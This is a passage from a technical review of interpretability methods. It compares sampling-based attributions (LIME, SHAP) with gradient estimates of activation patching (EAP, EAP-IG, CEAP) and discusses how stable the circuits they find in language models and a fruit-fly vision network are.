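The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes exact Shapley values. LIME and SHAP usually estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs on the same image differ. If the scores of two runs differ by 0.01 and the two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 10, even though the exact scores may be the same. Part of the measured sensitivity to the input may therefore be sampling noise. The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten multiplies the ratio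 by ten, and a gradient per pixel has a different scale from a LIME weight for a whole region.

Sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation, however. Occlusion involves no random sampling, and its maps also changed dramatically in one example when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to a digit. The search for the worst neighbour also used 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP instead of 200. This probably made them look more stable than they are, since a longer search can only raise the largest ratio found.

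Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only LIME and SHAP on tabular data, mostly with random forests. A random forest's output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee. Their tabular results are a useful warning for people who apply SHAP to tree models, but they are not evidence about neural networks.

SHAP scores from a single run still contain sampling noise. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this noise by running SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular data sets. They counted how many of the top features had score ranges separate enough to rank reliably. SHAP was generally steadier than LIME. For a random forest that predicts heart disease, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP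 in 36% (ties count for both). On two other data sets, SHAP's scores were practically the same in every run.

Such near-perfect repeatability can be misleading, because Conti and colleagues always used the same background data, from which SHAP draws its fill-in values. A different background sample would give different scores. If the output lies between 0 and 1, an average over 100 random rows can have a standard error of up to 0.05. The study's measure also counts two equally important features as unreliable, no matter how precisely their importance is estimated.

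The way a method fills in removed parts of an input also affects repeatability. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares three versions of LIME that replace removed image regions differently, with ten runs on each of 100 images. On a scale where 1 means all runs rank the regions identically, ordinary LIME scored 0.889 and the other two scored 0.852 and 0.723.

Agarwal and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison of how many samples attribution methods need, because their two methods, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, would give the same scores if computed exactly. On bankruptcy and online shopping data, SmoothGrad's scores were more stable than the LIME variant's for the same number of samples, and they stabilized after only about 200. This makes sense because each sample gives SmoothGrad a full gradient, with one number per feature, while LIME estimates all the weights by regression from a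 single output per sample. Derivatives can therefore make an attribution more stable when computing time is limited.

Recent direct comparisons of the two families are rare. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) chose DeepLIFT to explain their neural networks because it had behaved more consistently than other suitable methods in preliminary experiments. They also call LIME and SHAP non-robust, but based on earlier work. They measure robustness by comparing the feature ranking for a case with the rankings for realistic neighbouring cases that have the same predicted class. Using ranks avoids the problem with units, but sampling noise would still lower the robustness scores of LIME and SHAP.

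Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, mostly compare gradient and propagation methods with one another. They object that in common tests, weaknesses of the network count against the attribution method. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, so it was reasonable for the explanations to change. On an older measure of sensitivity, IG ranked last for a well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for a poorly trained one.

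Instead, they generate images that look similar and receive a similar score for the predicted class, then measure how much the attributions change. Their ranking of methods was the same for well-trained and poorly trained networks. But their criterion for a similar score is loose. It allows a difference of up to 5 in the class score that the network later converts into a probability, which can change the odds of the class by a factor of about 150 if the scores of the other classes stay the same.

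SmoothGrad was the second most robust method in this benchmark but had the lowest fidelity, while IG and the gradient times the input were less robust and more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. They measure fidelity by how well the summed scores of a group of pixels track the drop in output when baseline values replace those pixels. IG and the gradient times the input estimate such drops, whereas SmoothGrad estimates slopes, so some of the fidelity gap comes from the choice of measure.

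## Interventions on internal components and their gradient approximations

Researchers also choose between derivatives and interventions when they study which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The two approaches are easier to compare on internal components than on inputs because the network's connections form a known causal graph. The gradient methods used on components are also explicitly intended as quick estimates of an intervention's effect, so researchers can check an estimate by carrying out the intervention.

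### The effect that passes through one component

The effect of an input through one component is an indirect effect, like that of a regulator gene through its target. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's natural indirect effect is the change in health if patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. A trial can rarely measure this, because finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken with the drug requires treating that patient.

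We can run a neural network on both an original input and a changed one. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treat a neuron or an attention head (a component that passes information between words) as a mediator, a variable that transmits part of a cause's effect. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this increase is the total effect of the change. To measure the indirect effect, the part that passes through one neuron, they leave "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes after "man". A small share of the components carried much of the effect. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised the researchers because the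 network is so nonlinear.

In symbols, let $x$ be the original or "clean" input, $x'$ the altered or "corrupted" one, and $Z_e(x')$ the activation of component $e$ when the network runs on $x'$. Let $Y(x, z)$ be some measure of the output, such as the probability of "are" minus that of "is", for input $x$ with the component set to $z$. The natural indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE}_e = Y(x, Z_e(x')) - Y(x, Z_e(x))$$

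Activation patching directly computes the effect of changing a component's activation on the network's output. It runs the network on a corrupted sentence $x'$ and stores the component's activation, $Z_e(x')$. It then runs the network on the original sentence $x$, replacing the component's activation with the stored value and recomputing everything downstream. The effect is the resulting change in output. In Pearl's notation, the second run applies $do(Z_e = Z_e(x'))$. The result is exact, but only for this pair of inputs. A different corrupted sentence can give a different effect, just as a different baseline changes integrated gradients (IG).

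The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the output is the product of two components that are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one. Patching one corrupted value into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each component seems responsible for the whole output. But patching one clean value into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, so each component seems to have no effect. No score for a single component can capture this interaction. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ components would require patching every subset of them, which takes $2^n$ runs.

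### Replacing thousands of runs with a gradient

Patching components takes many runs of the model, even when done one at a time. In a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most other language models, each component receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Every component therefore has a connection, or edge, to every later one, and researchers usually want a score for each edge. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the computation required as proportional to the number of inputs times the number of components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching every edge for 1,000 pairs of sentences takes more than 32 million runs.

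Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects instead. They treat the output measure $L$ as a function of the activation on one edge and keep only the first-order term of its Taylor series, which is the slope at the clean activation times the size of the change. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, with clean activation $z_u$ and corrupted activation $z_u'$, this gives

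$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the derivative of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. They call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It is fast because $v$ receives a plain sum, so the derivative is the same for every edge that leads into $v$. One backward pass gives this derivative for all components, and one forward pass on each input gives all the differences $z_u' - z_u$. Two forward passes and one backward pass thus score every edge in the network, which makes 3,000 passes for the 1,000 pairs.

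A toy network shows what can go wrong. Its input $x$ feeds two components, A with activation $a = x^2$ and B with activation $b = x$, and its output is $a^2 + 0.8b$. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The table gives the drop in output that each method assigns to patching A or B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | 1 | 0.8 |
| EAP | 2 | 0.8 |
| EAP-IG | 0.67 | 0.8 |

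EAP is right about B because the output is linear in $b$. It overestimates the effect of A because it multiplies the slope at the clean activation, which is 2, by the full distance of 1, although the slope shrinks to zero over that distance. EAP can just as easily underestimate an effect. If the output has levelled off at the clean activation, as in the flat function where the plain gradient fails, EAP gives a score of zero to a component whose removal would change the output a lot.

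Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrow the remedy from IG. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over $m$ blends of the corrupted and clean inputs:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Because sentences themselves can't be blended, the method blends the lists of numbers that represent their words. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. It also works when the output measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and the normal output distributions. EAP fails completely with this measure because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient at the clean input is zero for every edge.

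In the toy network, EAP-IG gives A a score that is too low and ranks it behind B. (The 0.67 is the limit for many steps. With five steps, the formula gives 0.88.)

Researchers usually use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of edges responsible for one behaviour. Hanna and colleagues test a circuit by giving every edge outside it its corrupted activation and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour, a property they call faithfulness. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and circuits based on exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both. Earlier work judged circuits by their overlap with ones that researchers found by hand. Both methods' circuits overlapped well with these, even on tasks where EAP's were less faithful, so a large overlap does not guarantee that a circuit is faithful.

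### How close the estimates come

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, from which they infer that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is poor evidence for this because noise alone could explain it. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and when two sets of scores have equal spread, the slope of an ordinary regression line equals their correlation. They have stronger evidence from a few outlying edges, where they moved the activation gradually from clean to corrupted and saw the output level off, as in the toy network.

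Despite these errors, on two of three tasks EAP was better than ACDC, an automated search based on real patching, at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Estimates can be poor for most edges and still identify the few with large effects.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) made the comparison more systematically. Its network models the fruit fly's visual system, with connections taken from an anatomical map of the fly's brain, and estimates motion from moving images. The network has only 604 classes of connection, few enough for Dhawan to intervene on every one in three ways: cutting the connection, replacing its current with the average current from other films, and replacing it with the current from a different stimulus. The table shows how closely each gradient method's ranking of the connections matched their ranking by measured effect, for ten trained networks responding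 to a moving striped pattern (1 is perfect agreement).

| Score designed for | Measured effect of | EAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| cutting | cutting | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| cutting | average current | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| average current | average current | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| cutting | different stimulus | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| different stimulus | different stimulus | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Scores computed from the same gradients can agree well or badly with the measured effects, depending on whether they estimate the effect of the intervention that was performed. A first-order estimate multiplies a slope by the size of a change, so it must use the change that the intervention makes. For example, if a connection always carries a current of 5, cutting it may change the output a lot, but replacing its current with the average changes nothing, because the average is also 5. When the intervention replaced currents with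 their averages, matching the score to it raised EAP's agreement from 0.126 to 0.872, averaged over this behaviour and a second one.

The mismatch hurt the search for important connections much less. Even mismatched scores tended to rank the 20 most important connections near the top. But the best score for this search, the matched EAP score for the average current, had only about 13 of those 20 in its own top 20.

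EAP beat IG throughout this table, although Hanna and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite. This is probably because IG's path weakens all 604 connections together, while each measured effect comes from changing one. IG therefore averages gradients from networks that changing one connection would not produce. Averaging more gradients helps only if they come from states relevant to the intervention.

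Dhawan's study also shows that even exact single effects can reveal little about a circuit. When Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections and cut the rest, a median of 320 of the 604 were needed to reproduce the network's behaviour, even when the ranking came from the measured effects. Dhawan also tried replacing the other connections with their average current on the same film instead of cutting them. A greedy search then found sets with a median of 4.5 connections that reproduced the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases, but the set contained a path from the eye to the output in only three of those cases. The other sets could work without such a path because the averages carried information about the film into the network.

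In language models, Arora and colleagues avoid the problem of single effects by learning all the scores together. At each training step, they pick a random number $k$, keep roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, move the others towards their corrupted values, and adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After a single step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores equal those of IG up to a constant shift and a weighting of the path.

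Arora and colleagues' method leads the leaderboard of a public benchmark for locating circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures faithfulness by how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer relative to the full model, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1. At 5.6, the selected components favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. The method is therefore useful for finding components that promote an answer, but these circuits do not copy the model faithfully. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure that rewards small circuits for giving the right answer. By that measure, their method is ahead of IG or close behind it, depending on the kind of component.

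They also compared how the methods rank components. Exact patching ranked them similarly to their own method and the other strong ones. The weaker gradient methods agreed with these rankings on attention heads but not on MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each word position separately. The reliability of a gradient can therefore vary between kinds of component in the same model.

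Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report much worse agreement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents GPT-2 small's activations using a few active features from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and explained the classifier with SHAP, IG and the gradient times the input. To measure real effects, they changed a feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this raised the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

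For a small neural classifier on 116 features, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.20 to 0.28, and they did not predict the direction of the effects at all. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that they have found real causes.

The study is weaker evidence that the attributions were wrong, because the scores explain the classifier while the effects come from GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 does not use it when choosing between two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up to test the explanation against the system people want to understand. But the low correlations could then mean that the scores explain the classifier poorly, that the classifier is a poor stand-in for GPT-2,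 or both.

In another test, they edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they appended a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from other, randomly chosen features with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, but none enough to detect.

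### How much circuits vary

A method can track the exact effects closely and still give unstable results if the effects themselves vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, provide the most direct evidence on this. They computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, separately for each input, on two standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must work out that "Mary and John were in the shop, and John handed a drink to" continues with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. (The main text names only IOI, although its figure shows Greater-Than. The appendix contains the figure for IOI, and the paper's list of limitations confirms that the exact scores cover both tasks.)

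The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often close to half its mean, while for EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. Méloux and colleagues describe this as noise that EAP adds to the natural variation. However, EAP's scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects. Their ratio of standard deviation to mean was higher because their means were smaller by an even larger factor. If EAP underestimated every effect by the same factor, this ratio would not change, so its error must differ from input to input.

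An average score can still be reliable with these ratios. Over 1,000 inputs, its standard error is about 1.6% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 3.2% if the two are equal. But when researchers turn the averages into a circuit, a slight change in score can move an edge across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change by rebuilding them with EAP-IG and comparing them by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

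They varied the data in three ways. Bootstrap resampling, which draws inputs at random, with repeats, from the original data set, gave a mean overlap of 0.561. New data sets from the same generators gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Two circuits of equal size with these overlaps share about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges, respectively. The averages cover very different cases, as a selection of the results shows. Llama here is the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and the error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

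| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new data | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |

Méloux and colleagues' explanation for the gap between bootstrap and the other two is doubtful. They read it as a sign that circuits depend on the particular sample but survive changes of wording better. But a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample from the same source, so the two should give similar overlaps. The errors suggest that something else differed between the experiments. For IOI in Llama, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, while circuits from new data sets disagreed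 on only 15%, a larger difference than resampling the same sentences should cause.

Many of the unstable circuits also failed as explanations. Instability matters less in a circuit that contradicts the model on two thirds of inputs, since such a circuit would not be used anyway. However, the circuits for Greater-Than in Llama agreed with the model on about 79% of inputs and still had an overlap of only 0.42 under bootstrap resampling, so inaccurate circuits do not explain all of the instability. The perfect overlap for verb agreement in GPT-2 small also looks odd, because the paper reports both a divergence of exactly zero between the circuit's and the model's outputs and an error of 8%.

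The method's settings mattered even more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned version of Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical one. On Greater-Than, taking the median score over inputs instead of the sum, and patching in corrupted activations instead of average ones, reduced the overlap to 0.086, or about three shared edges between a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28. Yet the two circuits had nearly the same error, 20% and 19%. On IOI, one variant shared a single edge with the typical circuit.

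Varying many settings at once in GPT-2 small gave less bleak results. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task, so the methods consistently excluded the vast majority of edges as unimportant. They were much less consistent about the rest, and only four edges in the published list appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words. As they raised the noise strength from 0.01 to 5, the selected edges changed, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. They point out that changing the strength changes the question being asked, since the components that respond to a small disturbance need not be those that respond to a large one. Dhawan found the same difficulty with replacement currents, and a more precise calculation would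 not remove it.

They recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small would pass. A difference of one edge can also put a small circuit below the threshold. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and the smallest circuits in the study had only three edges.

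### Errors and real differences between inputs

"Instability" in these results covers several kinds of variation. Exact patching involves no estimation for a given pair of inputs, so if an edge has a large effect on one sentence and a small effect on another, the network uses that edge differently in the two cases. More data would improve the estimate of the average effect but would not remove this difference between sentences. Variation between bootstrap samples is sampling error. EAP's deviation from the exact effect is approximation error, as in the quadratic estimate of the average causal effect.

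Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to separate these cases. They start with the approximation. EAP-IG moves the input in equal steps from corrupted to clean and gives every gradient along the way the same weight. But a component's activation need not move in equal steps. In the toy network, A's activation is $x^2$, so halfway along the path it has covered only a quarter of its distance. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves:

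$$\mathrm{CEAP} = \int \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, dz \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \text{EAP-IG} = \Delta z \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, d\alpha$$

Here $z$ is one number in the activation, $\Delta z$ is its total change and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. An edge's score is the sum over the numbers it carries. For A, CEAP integrates $2a$ from 0 to 1 and gets exactly 1, which equals the effect of patching, so it correctly ranks A ahead of B.

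They prove that this holds more generally. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each branch of the network, CEAP always ranks the branches in the order of their patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. The proof is short because integrating the derivative of a branch's function over the change in its activation gives the total change in that function. Real transformers add up the outputs of their components, but later layers combine them in nonlinear ways, so the theorem covers only a simplified case. CEAP also needs small steps. With only five steps, it gives A a score of 0.74 and again ranks it below B. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both CEAP and EAP-IG.

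Wu and colleagues tested stability on four language models and three tasks by drawing four samples of 1,000 inputs from a set of about 10,000 and building a circuit from each. Overall, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness, so some of the variation under resampling was avoidable. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to their theorem, but the theorem concerns a correct ranking for one pair of inputs, and a method can be stable while making the same errors on every sample. The four samples also allow only six pairwise comparisons per setting.

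Another form of variation, in how faithful a circuit appears from sentence to sentence, turned out to come mostly from the metric. A circuit that is faithful on average can still seem to fail badly on particular sentences. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the gap between the circuit's response to a change of input and the model's, divided by the size of the model's response. If the model's response is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by just 0.2. For one sentence about verb agreement, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and around 80 for a larger one. The worst values occurred on sentences where the model barely responded, and the undivided gap tended to be smaller on those sentences.

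Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences about verb agreement, generated from a range of templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in another small model. In some of the agreement templates, the noun that determines the verb's form comes directly before the verb, and in others it comes earlier, which may be one reason the model needs different connections.

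Averaging over both groups could produce a circuit that describes neither, much as the average effect of 150 described neither input in the product example. The circuit could still look stable, as long as each data set contained the same mixture of templates. This may be why Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap under paraphrasing, while Wu and colleagues found almost none between some templates.

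Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since countless phrasings could still fall into a few groups, as the verb sentences did, and a researcher could then describe each group. But nobody yet has a principled way to predict which phrasings belong together. Wu and colleagues also tested whether training models to have few nonzero weights would force them to reuse one circuit. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models. But in one of the two tasks, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the overlap may have increased simply because fewer connections were available.

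Retraining can also change the circuit. In 25 of 50 versions of Dhawan's fly network, a greedy search found a small group of cell types that preserved the network's sensitivity to the direction of motion. These groups differed in composition, and the search found none in the other 25 versions. Greedy searches can miss solutions, so some of this variation may be search error. But the networks themselves also differ. When Dhawan silenced the same eight types of motion-detecting cell in every version, the behaviour largely collapsed in 40 of them and survived in two.

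These differences matter to anyone who wants to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another to make plural verbs more likely there too, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.
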